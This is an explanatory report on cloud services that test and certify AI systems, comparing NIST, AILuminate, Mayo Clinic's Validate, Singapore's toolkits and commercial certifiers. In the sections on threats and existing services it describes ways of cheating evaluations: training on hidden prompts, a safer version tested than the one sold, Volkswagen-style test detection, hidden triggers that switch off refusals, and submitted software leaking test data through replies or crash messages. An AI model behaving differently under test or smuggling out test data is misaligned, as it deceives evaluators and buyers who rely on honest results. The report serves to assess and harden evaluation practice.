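# Cloud platforms for testing and certifying AI software: how they work, and whether they can be trusted

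## How a hosted AI testing platform works and what it must protect

A hosted AI testing platform is an online service that tests AI systems built by other organisations. The applicant, a developer or vendor, submits a system through a web page or a network connection. The operator, the organisation that runs the platform, runs automated tests on the system and returns a report with scores. Some operators issue a certificate themselves. Others pass the results to a separate certification body, which decides whether the evidence justifies a certificate.

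The design comes from research competitions. To compare search engines or image classifiers, organisers traditionally sent every research group the same data, and each group ran its own program and returned the output for scoring. *Evaluation-as-a-Service* (Hanbury, Müller and colleagues, 2015) described a method that several competitions had by then adopted, in which the data stay on a central computer and the groups send their programs there. Organisers did this because some collections were too big to send, some changed from minute to minute, and some, such as patient records, nobody had permission to share. *SimLab* (2025), a proposal for a platform to test conversational search systems, lists standard tests and repeatable results as advantages, and the drawback that somebody has to maintain and fund the platform.

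Safety testing gives operators another reason to keep the data central. A developer who has the test questions can train a model on them, deliberately or by accident, which can raise its score without making it safer. This is called contamination, and *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites strong evidence of it in roughly half of the 31 models that an earlier team examined. Operators therefore keep a test set hidden from the applicant. The applicant also has secrets: the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), the code around them, and often real customer data.

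### Testing, certification and accreditation

A certificate records a decision about what a test measured. *AI Certification*, by Kuch and Kirmes, explains the terminology from the perspective of Germany's national accreditation body, where both work. It follows the ISO/IEC 17000 series, international standards on how to show that a product, process or organisation meets stated requirements. A company can assess its own product, and a customer can assess a supplier's, but in its terminology only an independent, accredited body may certify. That body follows a scheme, a document that lists the requirements and the methods for checking them, and continues to monitor the product after issuing the certificate. In accreditation, an official body checks that the certifier or laboratory is competent, impartial and consistent, largely so that other countries will accept its results. In European Union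 law, a notified body is a certification body officially designated to assess products.

Suppose a chatbot refuses 990 out of 1,000 requests that it should refuse. That count is a test result. A certificate is a statement that the chatbot meets a scheme's requirement on refusals. The accreditation body examines the people and procedures behind that statement, and may never see the chatbot. By these definitions, an unaccredited platform that sells "certificates" is selling test reports.

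*Rethinking Certification for Trustworthy Machine Learning-Based Applications* (Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues, 2023) traces test-based software certification to the Orange Book, the US Defense Department's 1985 criteria for trusted computer systems. The paper describes a traditional certification scheme as having three parts: a property to prove (such as confidentiality), a target (a particular application) and a way of collecting evidence (such as a set of test cases). A certification authority specifies all three, and an accredited laboratory runs the tests.

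Older certification schemes are poorly suited to software that has learned its behaviour from data. Its behaviour is statistical, so there is no fixed specification to test against. There is also no agreed definition of fairness or robustness that is independent of the test used to measure it. And the behaviour depends on training data and a training process that the older schemes never examined. Anisetti and colleagues give the example of a malware detector that has to withstand attackers who disguise their programs. Its training data passed inspection because no planted samples were found, but its training process lacked both of the hardening techniques that the scheme required. The finished detector then missed every disguised sample, when the scheme required it to catch more than 95 per cent. Testing only the finished detector would have led to the same verdict but would not have revealed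 the likely reason for the failure.

Developers also keep changing their models, so a certificate can cover a version that is no longer in use. Anisetti and colleagues conclude that certification has to continue throughout each model's life. Kuch and Kirmes think existing procedures can cope with AI, but that standards bodies have yet to settle what counts as a robust model or an acceptably biased data set. For complex models, they regard certification of the developer's management system as the only available basis for trust. That seems too strong for a narrow question such as refusals, which a tester can measure directly. But it is a fair warning about the pass mark, since there is no agreed basis for choosing 990 rather than 950.

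### One application from start to finish

In this invented example, a furniture retailer wants a certificate for the chatbot that answers its customers. The stages in the example combine the competition platforms described by Hanbury and colleagues with two later proposals. *The Sandbox Configurator* (Buscemi, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) maps out testing inside the European Union's regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials that end in a report, not a certificate. *Towards AI Transparency and Accountability* (Buckley, Byrne and colleagues) proposes that automated tests feed public registers of AI systems.

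The retailer first submits an application form describing what the chatbot is for, who uses it, in which languages, and what it can do besides talk (look up an order, change an address, grant a refund). The operator and the retailer then agree on whether to test the language model alone or together with the retailer's instructions, filters and order database, which is the system customers use. In the sandbox process that Buscemi and colleagues describe, experts turn the agreed aims into types of test and then into specific methods. Here the chatbot should refuse harmful requests, so it is given a hidden set of 1,000 prompts and must refuse at least 990 to pass. Some prompts ask for another customer's address, some for help with a fraudulent return, and some for dangerous advice unrelated to furniture. The retailer learns the goal and structure of the test but not its content, as Buckley and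 colleagues recommend.

The retailer then submits its software. If it uploads files, the operator computes a hash of each one, a short fingerprint that changes if anybody alters even a single character. The operator stores the hash with the settings that affect the answers, such as the retailer's standing instructions to the model and how random its replies are. Settings matter even for conventional programs. Wasik, Antczak and colleagues (2018) warn in *Evaluation as a Service architecture and crowdsourced problems solving* that an algorithm's measured performance depends heavily on the processor, the memory, the operating system and even the compiler options.

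The operator now has to run untrusted software on its own machines, which Hanbury and colleagues list as a drawback of the approach. It scans the upload for malicious code, including in the model files, because some common formats can run commands when loaded. An automatic trial then checks that the chatbot starts, accepts questions in the agreed format and answers in time. If the trial fails, the retailer gets an error message and can try again, without seeing any of the hidden prompts.

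For the real run, the operator gives the chatbot its own test environment: the computers, network rules and software used for the test. The hardware often belongs to a cloud company and runs work for several customers, called tenants, at the same time. The isolation has to keep tenants apart and stop the chatbot from sending the prompts back to its developer. VISCERAL, a European competition on medical images that Hanbury and colleagues describe, had entrants install their software on virtual machines (simulated computers, each with its own operating system) in the cloud. To prevent such leaks, the organisers locked the entrants out when the test phase began, took over the machines and connected them to separate storage that held the test images. In the retailer's case, the operator feeds in the 1,000 prompts and records the replies in a log that it controls.

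A scoring program sorts the replies into refusals and non-refusals. Many are easy to sort, but a crude scorer will count a reply as a refusal if it opens with an apology and then explains how people usually do what the prompt asked about. So the operator's staff read the doubtful replies and a random sample of the rest. These reviewers then know some of the hidden prompts and must keep them secret too. Scoring only refusals would also give full marks to a chatbot that refuses everything, so a sensible scheme includes some ordinary questions that the chatbot should answer, such as questions about sofas.

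The certification body receives the report, checks that the run followed the scheme, and decides whether to certify the chatbot. If it does, it records the chatbot version, test version, date and scope on the certificate and adds an entry to a public register. Buckley and colleagues propose that a system should keep the same identification number in every country's register, so that buyers can look up its results and compare it with rivals. The entry cannot be very detailed, because publishing the failed prompts would reveal part of the hidden test set. For confidential test data, Buckley and colleagues would release summary statistics at most.

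Then the operator deletes what it no longer needs, but the proposals disagree about what to keep. Hanbury and colleagues imagine a platform that keeps the outputs and destroys the virtual machine as soon as it has produced results. Buscemi and colleagues require long-term storage and a log that reveals any tampering, so that an authority can check the work later. Once the operator deletes the model, nobody can repeat a disputed test unless the retailer has kept a copy, which can be verified only against the stored hash. But a reader could guess many of the prompts from any replies the operator keeps.

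Three months later the retailer rewrites the chatbot's instructions and moves to a newer model. The certificate covers the old version, so the scheme needs rules for which changes require a fresh test. A new model does, but a new colour for the chat window presumably doesn't. The operator must also decide whether it can reuse the same 1,000 prompts. That depends on whether the retailer could have seen them, which depends on how it handed over the chatbot.

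### Four ways to hand over a system

The method of submission limits how deeply a tester can examine a model. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) describes four levels of access. With black-box access, the tester sends inputs and reads outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. "De facto white-box" access lets the tester run any process on the model without being able to copy its weights, and white-box access is complete. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports wide academic agreement that deeper access permits more scrutiny, and notes a gap between the secure arrangements that are possible and those that anyone has put in place. A tester needs only black-box access to count the chatbot's refusals, but may need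 deeper access to find out whether a hidden trigger switches them off.

When an applicant **uploads its model files**, it sends the operator the weights and the code that runs them, and the operator does the rest. The operator holds the model, the prompts and the logs, so it can look inside the model and repeat the test next year on identical files. This is the best arrangement for keeping the test secret but the worst for keeping the model secret. Owners of the most advanced models have mostly declined it. Trask and colleagues know of no case in which an outside tester received an unprotected copy of such a model's weights to keep a test set secret. Many small applicants could not use this arrangement. If the retailer rents its language model from a large developer, as many companies do, it has no weights to send.

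**Upload of a container.** A container is a package that holds a program and everything the program needs to run. Containers on the same computer share its operating system, so they are less isolated from each other than virtual machines are. The retailer packages the chatbot with its filters and settings, so the operator tests the same system that customers use. The operator again holds all the assets, but it may not understand them equally well, because a container can hold compiled code that outsiders can't easily read. Such code could save the prompts and hide them in the replies or error messages. The operator therefore has to control what goes back to the applicant as well as cut the network connection. In the platform that Hanbury and colleagues imagine, the applicant gets back only scores.

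The operator can test a chatbot through the applicant's API (application programming interface), a channel through which one program sends requests to another. The operator's test program sends prompts over the internet, and the chatbot answers from wherever it normally runs. The applicant doesn't have to hand over the model, so this works even if the model is rented. However, every prompt reaches the applicant's side as readable text. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) describes this as the common practice for outside tests of proprietary models and explains why it makes testers uneasy. Some developers promise zero data retention, meaning that they store neither the inputs nor the outputs, but Bucknall, Trager and Osborne doubt that a tester could verify the promise. The makers of ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles,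 responded to the risk by splitting their private material. They tested OpenAI's o3 model on a "semi-private" set that they were prepared to see leak, and kept the fully private set away from it.

Buckley and colleagues favour a variant in which the operator runs the server and the applicant's system logs in to collect questions and submit answers. This makes testing easier to automate, but it does not keep the questions secret if the applicant's machines do the answering. Tests run over an API are also hard to repeat. Hanbury and colleagues observed that competition organisers could not rely on participants to keep a web service running long after the event.

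**The applicant can run the test program on its own computers.** The operator sends a package with the prompts, the scoring program and a log, and the model stays where it is. Buscemi and colleagues design their test environments to be portable for this purpose. In one of their illustrative cases, a maker of street cameras first runs the environment on its own infrastructure, with outside experts in charge. This arrangement suits applicants with sensitive data and can support de facto white-box tests, since the package can examine the model in place. But the applicant controls the machines that hold the prompts and logs. Unless the operator's staff supervise the run, or special hardware shields the package from the computer's owner, the operator has only the applicant's word that the program ran unaltered.

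| Way of submitting | Who holds the model | Who holds the test data | Who holds the logs | Deepest access for the tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model files | Operator (a copy) | Operator | Operator | White-box |
| Container | Operator (a copy, perhaps in unreadable form) | Operator | Operator | Black-box to white-box, depending on the contents |
| Applicant's API | Applicant, or the firm that rents it the model | Operator, but the applicant's side can read each prompt | Both sides, separately | Usually black-box |
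| Test program at the applicant's site | Applicant | Applicant's machines, during the run at least | Applicant's machines first, then the operator | Up to de facto white-box |

If the retailer rents its model, it will probably end up using an API. It could put its filters and instructions in a container, but the container would have to call the model's owner over the network for every reply, which reopens the channel isolation is meant to close. The owner would then receive the prompts, although it is not a party to the application and may have made no promise to the operator.

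### What can go wrong, and at whose hands

A breach of confidentiality occurs when someone reads data they have no right to read. During submission, an eavesdropper or an employee may copy the weights. During the run, the prompts may leak to the applicant. During human review, a contractor may see a real customer's name and address because the retailer tested with real orders. After the run, a forgotten backup may still contain data the operator said it had deleted.

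Integrity fails when the reported result is not the result of the stated test on the stated system. The retailer may submit an unusually cautious version of its chatbot and put a more obliging one on its website. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software recognised the official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel and reduced the pollution controls in normal driving. They add that an AI developer would not need such a sophisticated method, because it usually knows when a test is taking place and keeps control of the system. Integrity can also fail on the operator's side, if a faulty scorer counts polite compliance as refusal or an employee raises 985 to 990 for a good customer. An entry left unchanged in the register after the system is updated can also be false without anyone intending it.

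Auditability means that an outsider can find out afterwards which of these things happened, if any. It depends on the run record, which stores the versions, settings, times and results of one test run. A platform loses auditability at submission if nobody hashes what was submitted, during scoring if reviewers change verdicts without leaving a trace, and at deletion if the operator discards the evidence along with the model. Even an honestly run test can lack auditability, and its certificate then rests on trust in the operator.

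These aims conflict, and Bucknall and colleagues define the conflict precisely. Each side has things it wants to keep private and things it needs from the other. There is a privacy problem if what one side needs overlaps with what the other wants to hide, and a mutual privacy problem if there is an overlap in both directions. The tester needs the exact version of the model, perhaps its internals, and perhaps a copy without safeguards. The applicant wants assurance that the tester stays within the agreed limits and looks after the model properly. The simplest way to get that assurance is to watch the tester at work, which means seeing the test questions, even though the applicant doesn't need the questions themselves.

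The table sets out the threats by asset.

| Asset | Owner | Dishonest applicant | Dishonest or careless operator | Another tenant | Cloud provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights and code | Applicant, or the firm that rents it the model | Submits a safer version than the one on sale | Copies them, or leaves a password where an outsider finds it | Breaks through the isolation and copies them | Could read them while the model runs |
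| Hidden prompts | Operator | Records them and trains on them | Leaks them, or passes hints to a favoured applicant | Steals them to prepare its own application | Could read them during the run |
| Customer data in the test | The customers; the applicant answers for it | Sends it without permission | Keeps it after the deletion date | Reads it from shared storage | Could read it in storage or in use |
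| Scores and certificate | Operator and certification body | Displays the certificate on a different version | Runs an easier test or alters a score | Disturbs the run so that replies fail or time out | Could run another program and return false results |
| Run records | Operator | Sends in false logs from its own machines | Records too little, or edits the record later | Overwrites or deletes them | Could alter stored records |

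The cloud provider's column is in the conditional because Trask and colleagues, several of whom work at Google, itself a cloud provider, call the untrustworthy provider a theoretical problem. They divide the problem into privacy (the provider can see all the data its computers process) and veracity (it can pretend to run one program while running another). A large cloud company would risk a great deal by helping a furniture retailer cheat on a refusal test. It is easier to imagine a provider being tempted to abuse its access when the model weights belong to a direct competitor. The operator's column may deserve the most attention from an ordinary applicant, because an operator can do harm through carelessness, without any motive.

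The applicant has the most obvious motive to cheat because it wants the certificate. Buckley and colleagues suggest an inexpensive check. The operator splits its prompts into two similar halves, publishes one, and keeps the other hidden on machines with no outside connection. It then compares three scores: the applicant's own result on the public half, the operator's result on the same half, and the operator's result on the hidden half. If the two scores on the public half disagree, someone has made a mistake or invented a number. If they agree but the score on the hidden half is worse, the public prompts were probably used in training, or the applicant tuned the system to them.

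The comparison does not catch a retailer that passes the test honestly and then puts a different chatbot on its website. Catching this requires a certificate that stays linked to the version in use. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that each version could carry an arbitrary identifier, which would reveal nothing about how the model works. This is easy to implement, but a retailer that assigns its own identifiers can give the same one to two different models.

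## What existing testing services take from applicants

Several organisations already run services of the kinds described above, but they differ widely in how much they publish about them. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, makes developers sign an agreement that anyone can read, while some private operators publish little beyond a sales page. NIST's tests of face recognition software have the most detailed public rules of the services discussed here, so they are a useful standard for judging the others.

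### NIST's face recognition tests

NIST runs two main kinds of face recognition test. In a 1:1 test, the software decides whether two photographs show the same person, as a passport gate does. In a 1:N test, it searches a large collection for one face. NIST used to call the programme the Face Recognition Vendor Test. It explains on its web page *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016, updated April 2025) that the new names did not change the submission procedures. Biometric Update counted more than 350 algorithms in the 1:1 test in March 2026 (*Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*).

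Developers submit compiled software. NIST's *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024* (2024) lists the steps for a video test, which is free to enter. The developer adapts its software to a published interface, runs it through a validation program on its own computer, encrypts the resulting package and gives NIST a download link. According to NIST's instructions, the encryption keeps the software private in transit. A digital signature proves who sent it.

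When the package arrives, NIST runs the validation images again. *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) explains that this step only confirms that the software gives the same outputs on NIST's computer as on the developer's. The validation images don't necessarily resemble the hidden ones, so a developer gains little by tuning its software to them. NIST then measures the software's speed, runs the full test on the hidden images and publishes a report.

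During the test, the software may use only the computer's main memory unless the interface specifically allows other resources. If NIST detects an attempt to open a network connection or read another resource, it stops all of the submitting organisation's tests, deletes its reports and may make the violation public. The software also may not learn from the test images.

Scores can also leak information about hidden data. If a developer keeps making changes to its software and retains those that raise its score on passport photographs, the software will eventually suit NIST's particular photographs, although the developer has never seen one. Grother and colleagues give this kind of tuning as one of two reasons why NIST accepts only one submission from each developer every four months (the other is the cost of computing). They also say that if the software crashes, NIST emails the developer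 whatever diagnostic information it has. A dishonest developer could make its software crash on purpose and plant traces of the test images in these messages, and Grother and colleagues don't mention any check for this.

NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* (2021) sets the terms for developers entering the 1:N test. NIST promises to protect the software as confidential business information and not to give it to any third party without written permission. It may use the software only for the agreed test and to rerun earlier tests if it later discovers errors. Rerunning tests requires keeping a copy, but the agreement sets no date for deleting it. A developer can withdraw without leaving a record only until NIST receives the software. After that, NIST publishes all the results under the organisation's name. A developer therefore can't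 keep a bad result from being published, but it can move one off the main results page by submitting newer algorithms, because NIST normally shows only each developer's two most recent algorithms there.

Under the agreement, the submitted software does not have to be in use or on sale, which limits what buyers can conclude from the results. A company can send NIST a research prototype and sell its customers something else without breaking any rule. The digital signature proves who sent the software and the validation step proves that it arrived intact, but neither shows that it is the product the company sells. NIST does not claim that they do. It issues no certificates and requires anyone who quotes a result to add that NIST is not endorsing the product.

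In July 2026 NIST opened a broader service, the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE). Under the road map that NIST (2026) published at the launch, data providers supply a task and data sets that nobody else can access, and model providers supply models for NIST to test on that data in a closed environment. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists three tests so far: 641 trials on measurements from quantum dots (tiny semiconductor devices), 10,000 on images of the human genome, and 3,000 on recognising public safety events in images. NIST posts a margin of error with each score. For example, in *AITE Test Results*, NIST's own example model has an error of 0.27 on the quantum dot test, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 0.30.

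At its launch AITE had results from only that one model, so its rules have not yet been tested on a difficult applicant. In its *FAQs*, NIST promises to protect submitted data and models as "controlled unclassified information", a US government category for sensitive material that is not secret. But the road map lists adequate security for such data as a feature of the finished programme, so an early applicant should ask which protections are already in place. NIST also warns that a model's results on these tests may not carry over to new data and tasks.

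### Medical models and patient records

Testing medical AI requires protecting patient privacy as well as the usual secrets. MedPerf, a platform for testing medical models, sends the model to hospitals so that patient data stay there. The developer must therefore trust several hospitals with its model, rather than the single operator of a central platform.

Mayo Clinic Platform, part of the large American hospital group Mayo Clinic, sells a central testing service called Validate. It tests a model on de-identified records (those stripped of names and other identifying details) from Mayo and partner institutions, and advertises data on more than ten million patients. The developer answers some onboarding questions and packages the model, and Mayo's staff do most of the remaining work. Matching the model to the data can take two to three weeks. After the run, software analyzes the results and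 writes the report fully automatically, although Mayo also offers consulting. The report covers sensitivity (the share of sick patients the model identifies), specificity (the share of healthy patients it correctly clears) and bias between groups of patients.

Mayo assures developers that Validate protects their intellectual property "using highly secure methods in a protected environment". On its product page, it does not describe the methods, say which of its staff can open the model, or give a date for deleting it, though these details may well be in the contract. Mayo also promises a report that reassures customers that the model is effective, accurate and free of bias. No honest tester can promise that before the test, so this is best read as advertising. Developers can publicise their scores in cooperation with Mayo, but Mayo doesn't mention any duty to publish. If publication is optional,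 buyers will mostly see the good reports, which makes a published Validate score weaker evidence than a NIST result of the same quality.

### AILuminate: hidden prompts sent to the vendor

AILuminate is the closest of these services to the refusal test in the furniture retailer's example. MLCommons, an association with members from industry and universities, built it to grade the safety of general-purpose chatbots. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* describes version 1.1, which has 12,000 hidden prompts per language, 1,000 for each of 12 hazard categories. Another 12,000 prompts are public, for practice. MLCommons balanced the two sets so that a chatbot should score about the same on both. Each prompt is a single message, so the test does not cover harm that develops over a long conversation.

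The applicant does not hand over code or weights. MLCommons sends prompts to the chatbot and records the replies, and a group of specialised AI models judges whether each reply breaks the rules. The chatbot may run on a server belonging to the vendor, a hosting company or MLCommons. MLCommons keeps the replies for benchmark-related purposes, such as checking the accuracy of those judges, but gives no time limit. When the vendor runs the server, the test has the usual weakness of testing over an API, and MLCommons warns that recorded prompts can easily end up in later training data by accident. Researchers have tried to fix this by running AILuminate prompts inside a secure enclave, a hardware-protected area designed to be unreadable even to the computer's owner.

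The grades are mostly relative. MLCommons compares each chatbot with reference models, which it chooses from the safest openly available models with fewer than 15 billion weights. Suppose the reference gives 300 unsafe replies to the 12,000 prompts. A chatbot is then "Very Good" with fewer than 150 unsafe replies, "Good" with 150 to 450, "Fair" with more than 450, and "Poor" with more than 900. Only "Excellent" has a fixed limit, which is under 0.1 per cent, or fewer than 12 unsafe replies. MLCommons describes "Good" in one place as a competitive level of safety and in another as the minimum acceptable level, and a buyer might act differently depending on which description they read.

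MLCommons acknowledges that a chatbot could get a good grade by giving useless answers, because the test doesn't measure usefulness. It considers such a chatbot an outlier, which is probably right for products that have to attract customers.

To protect its hidden prompts, MLCommons gives applicants only their final grades, without a list of failed prompts. It also keeps the judging models secret, so an applicant who suspects a scoring mistake can write to MLCommons but can't check the scoring independently. This matters because MLCommons accepts that the judging models sometimes make mistakes. It argues that a few mistakes make little difference across so many prompts, which is true if they are scattered. But if the models consistently misclassified one chatbot's polite way of refusing, adding prompts wouldn't help because the same mistake would recur.

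An applicant can prepare with an online practice test that uses the same secret judges as the official test. In *Technical Users*, MLCommons offers to connect its online tests to a developer's own testing system. This helps honest developers find faults before the official test, but it also lets a developer learn what the judges accept. MLCommons asks applicants not to train on the practice prompts, because their practice scores would no longer predict their official ones. It doesn't describe any way to check whether they comply.

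The rules for advertising a grade are stricter. The *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* allow only official results to appear in public, and a company that quotes a grade must name the system, the benchmark version, the language and the date it looked up the result. Nobody may compare results across versions or languages. These rules prevent the most common kind of exaggeration, which is quoting a grade without saying what earned it.

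MLCommons wants to turn the benchmark into a regular commercial service. Its *AILuminate Global Assurance* (2026) announced "benchmarking as a service", with practice and official tests built into a developer's routine before release, and a simple risk label for people who buy AI systems. The backers include Google and Microsoft, both of which sell chatbots that the service could grade. MLCommons has responded to the general worry about conflicts of interest by pointing to its directors' legal duties to the organisation, its open process for defining tests and its use of several outside suppliers for the prompts. Outsiders can examine these three safeguards, at least in part. MLCommons also believes that vendors have little long-term reason to cheat, which is harder to accept because it hides half its prompts to prevent cheating.

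### Singapore's services and toolkits

Singapore's government has supported both a hosted service and software that companies run themselves. GovTech, the government's technology agency, built the hosted service, Litmus, for public sector teams that develop applications with generative AI. In March 2026 GovTech's *Litmus* page still described it as a "proof of concept". According to GovTech's *Features & Roadmap* (2025), a team can connect its application to Litmus so that the tests run automatically each time a programmer saves a change or the team releases a version. An older edition of the *Litmus* page says the service follows government standards on security and data protection. GovTech's feature list gives no retention period for prompts and replies. This may matter less here than elsewhere because the applicant and the operator belong to the same government, but citizens' data could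 still pass through the tests.

With AI Verify and Project Moonshot, the user runs the tests. AI Verify covers conventional machine learning models, such as one that sorts loan applications. The user loads the model as a file or connects to it, adds a data set and fills in a checklist about how the organisation manages the system. The software then tests for fairness, explainability and robustness. According to AI Verify Foundation's *How it works*, the user can also decide which tests to include and design the report page by page. Project Moonshot does similar work for applications built on language models. Singapore Law Watch's *S'pore rolls out new toolkit to test gen AI safety* reported that organisations only have to connect it to their application and choose from existing criteria. GovTech contributed a test for vulgar Singlish, Singapore's local variety of English. Because the toolkit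 is open, people can add tests like this one for harms that a global benchmark would miss.

This design removes most of the applicant's worries about confidentiality, since the model and the data can stay on the applicant's own systems. But buyers lose most of their assurance, because the applicant has an interest in the result and chooses the data, the tests and the layout of the report. An outside tester can use the same software, and AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Primer* (2023) describes both self-assessment and independent assessment. A buyer who receives an AI Verify report therefore needs to know who ran the tests.

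Singapore's regulators have kept such testing voluntary. The Infocomm Media Development Authority's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) is a set of guidelines that draws on a pilot in which more than 30 companies took part in testing real applications.

### Schemes that issue certificates

TÜV AUSTRIA, a testing and certification company, has been developing an audit catalogue for AI with scientific partners since 2019. According to *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025), the catalogue covers secure software development, functional requirements, and ethics and data privacy. For the functional part, the applicant must first define the application domain statistically, as the population of cases for which the certificate should hold. The required minimum performance depends on the risk. The auditors then rely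 on statistical tests with independently sampled data.

For a model that finds fractures in X-rays, "X-rays" is too vague a domain, because the model may work on adults and fail on children. A tester can draw a random sample from a more precisely defined population, such as "wrist X-rays of adults from Austrian emergency departments". If the model does well on the sample, the result supports a claim about that population only. A fresh sample also has an advantage over the fixed collections of NIST and MLCommons, because nobody can have trained on records that the tester has only just collected. The tester therefore doesn't have to guard the same questions for years. However, collecting and labelling new data for every applicant is expensive.

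Schweighofer and colleagues also list mistakes they encountered when applying the catalogue, including poorly defined domains, neglected biases and data leakage, which contaminates the training data. An automatic test would probably miss a poorly defined domain, because the software can only measure performance on the data it receives. A person has to find that mistake by asking where the model will be used.

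In Korea, the Telecommunications Technology Association runs a reliability certification for AI, and a separate scheme called AISC certifies the safety of AI and other software. Kiwa's *AI•SW Safety Certification Service*, a short notice, describes AISC as the first of its kind in the world. Kiwa, a certification company, runs AISC with an industry federation and Testworks, a testing organisation accredited under Korea's national scheme. The accreditation is a good sign, but it covers only particular kinds of test, and the notice doesn't say which. It also doesn't say what applicants have to submit.

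Validaitor, a commercial platform, advertises the fastest route to a certificate. In *Safety & Trust for Artificial Intelligence*, the company claims that it can certify a model automatically as long as the customer uses its tests, and that customers can change their models as fast as they like. It says the tests run in the background each time a customer submits a new model. Validaitor also promises "full privacy" because it uses black-box testing. That promise is too broad. Black-box testing keeps the weights with the customer, but the tester still receives every reply, and a reply from the retailer's chatbot could contain a shopper's address.

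The page doesn't name an accreditation body or a published scheme behind the certificates. Unless one exists, the certificates are what Kuch and Kirmes call test reports. A report can still help a development team catch faults early. It is weaker evidence for the team's customers, because the company that sells the tests also decides what counts as a pass.

### The services compared

The table compares the services that test a submitted or connected system. "Not stated" means that the information is not in the operator's pages and rules discussed above, though it may be in a contract, a detailed test plan or a privacy policy.

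| Service | What the applicant hands over | Where the test runs | Who sees the test data | What the operator keeps, and for how long | Does a person review the result? | What the result covers | After an update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST face recognition tests | Compiled software, settings and documentation | NIST's computers | NIST; the software during the run | The software, for the test and any re-runs; period not stated | Not stated | The submitted algorithm, which need not be on sale | New submission, at most once every four months |
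| NIST AITE | A model that fits NIST's interface | NIST's closed test environment | NIST and the data provider | Not stated | Not stated | A named model on a named task and data set | Not stated |
| Validate, from Mayo Clinic Platform | A packaged model and answers to onboarding questions | A "protected environment" | Not stated | Not stated | Automatic report; consulting available | Accuracy and bias on records from Mayo and its partners | Not stated |
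| AILuminate official test, from MLCommons | Access to the running chatbot, but no code | A server of the vendor, a hosting company or MLCommons | MLCommons and whoever runs the server | Replies; period not stated | Automatic scoring; human review not stated | One fixed configuration, in one language, on one benchmark version | Counts as a different system |
| Litmus, from GovTech | A connection to the application | Hosted service; location not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Test report for the application | Tests can run again at every change |
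| AI Verify and Project Moonshot | Nothing, if the user tests its own system | Wherever the user runs the software | The user | Up to the user | Up to the user | The tests the user selected | The user decides whether to test again |
| Validaitor (vendor's claims) | Black-box access | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Certification is automatic | Validaitor's own tests | Tests run again automatically |

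None of the operators in the table gives a retention period, although applicants could easily understand and compare them. The replies MLCommons keeps are less valuable to a thief than the software NIST keeps, but both could cause harm if they leaked. NIST and Mayo take the most from applicants and are also the best able to keep their test data secret from them. This is the exchange of secrets described earlier, and none of these services avoids it.

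### Certifying a product that keeps changing

A certificate for one exact version is easy to define but can be expensive to maintain. Asia Business Daily's *Kang Dohyun, 2nd Vice Minister, "Comprehensive Review of National Certification System"* reported on a March 2024 meeting between Korea's vice minister for science and companies that sell software as an online service. Choi Yujin, chief executive of Classum, complained that firms had to obtain GS certification, a national quality mark for software in general rather than AI specifically, again every time they updated a version. She said this made the pattern of adoption among business customers unclear. Other executives complained about a separate security certificate for cloud services, citing a long queue at the responsible agency and costs of tens of millions of won. The vice minister promised to review their complaints.

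Choi stands to benefit from easier certification, and the newspaper did not report how much repeating the GS process costs or how strictly the rule applies to small updates. Still, any strict rule of this kind would cause the difficulty she describes. If every version needs a certificate and certification takes a month, a company that updates its product every week must either sell uncertified versions or update less often.

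The rule can be stricter for AI systems. MLCommons considers a chatbot a different system after any change that affects how it turns a prompt into a reply. Its examples are changes to the standing instructions and to the setting that controls randomness. The furniture retailer would lose its grade if it rewrote a few lines of its instructions. It could also lose the grade even if it changed nothing itself, because the company that rents it the language model might replace the model. MLCommons has good reason to be strict, since a small change to the instructions can alter what a chatbot refuses. But under this rule, buyers would find few products whose current version has a valid grade.

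Testing automatically after every change, as Litmus and Validaitor offer to do, is cheap and keeps the result current, but it conflicts with the rule NIST uses to protect its hidden images. Under NIST's limit, a developer with weekly releases could get only about three of its 52 versions tested each year. If NIST tested all 52, the developer would get 52 scores to tune against. An operator can reduce this problem by revealing less each time. A five-step grade from MLCommons reveals much less than an exact error rate, although the applicant gets one for each hazard category as well as the overall grade.

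A reasonable compromise would be to run public practice prompts after every change and reserve the hidden ones for scheduled tests and major changes. AILuminate already has the two matched sets of prompts this would require. The scheme would still need to define a major change, preferably by its effect rather than the size of the edit, since one new sentence telling the chatbot always to help the customer could do more damage than a new model. For example, a change could count as major if it lowered the score on the practice prompts by more than a set amount. This test works only while the applicant has not trained on the practice prompts.

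A certificate can go out of date even if the model never changes. Schweighofer and colleagues name missing controls for distribution drift as another common mistake. Drift means that the cases a system handles in use gradually stop resembling those in the test. If the hospitals in the fracture example buy new X-ray machines, the images change and the old result no longer describes the model's performance, even though the file's hash has not changed. A certificate tied to a version therefore needs an expiry date or some monitoring of the product in use.

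### How far public documents can be trusted

An operator's published rules are most convincing where they count against the operator or limit its claims. NIST has no reason to invent the clause that lets companies submit software they don't sell, and MLCommons gains nothing by admitting that a useless chatbot could score well, so applicants and buyers can rely on these statements. Assurances about security are less convincing, because a careless operator would describe its protected environment in much the same words as a careful one.

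A signed agreement deserves more weight than a product page because the parties have accepted obligations, but its legal terms can weaken the operator's promises. Participants in NIST's 1:N test agree not to file any claim related to the test against the agency's staff, contractors or sponsors. Rules on NIST's website also override the agreement where the two differ, so the terms can change after signature. MLCommons disclaims liability for losses from the use of its benchmarks, even those caused by gross negligence. A developer whose software leaked from either organisation might therefore find it hard to recover anything, whatever care the operator had promised. A court could, however, limit how far such terms apply.

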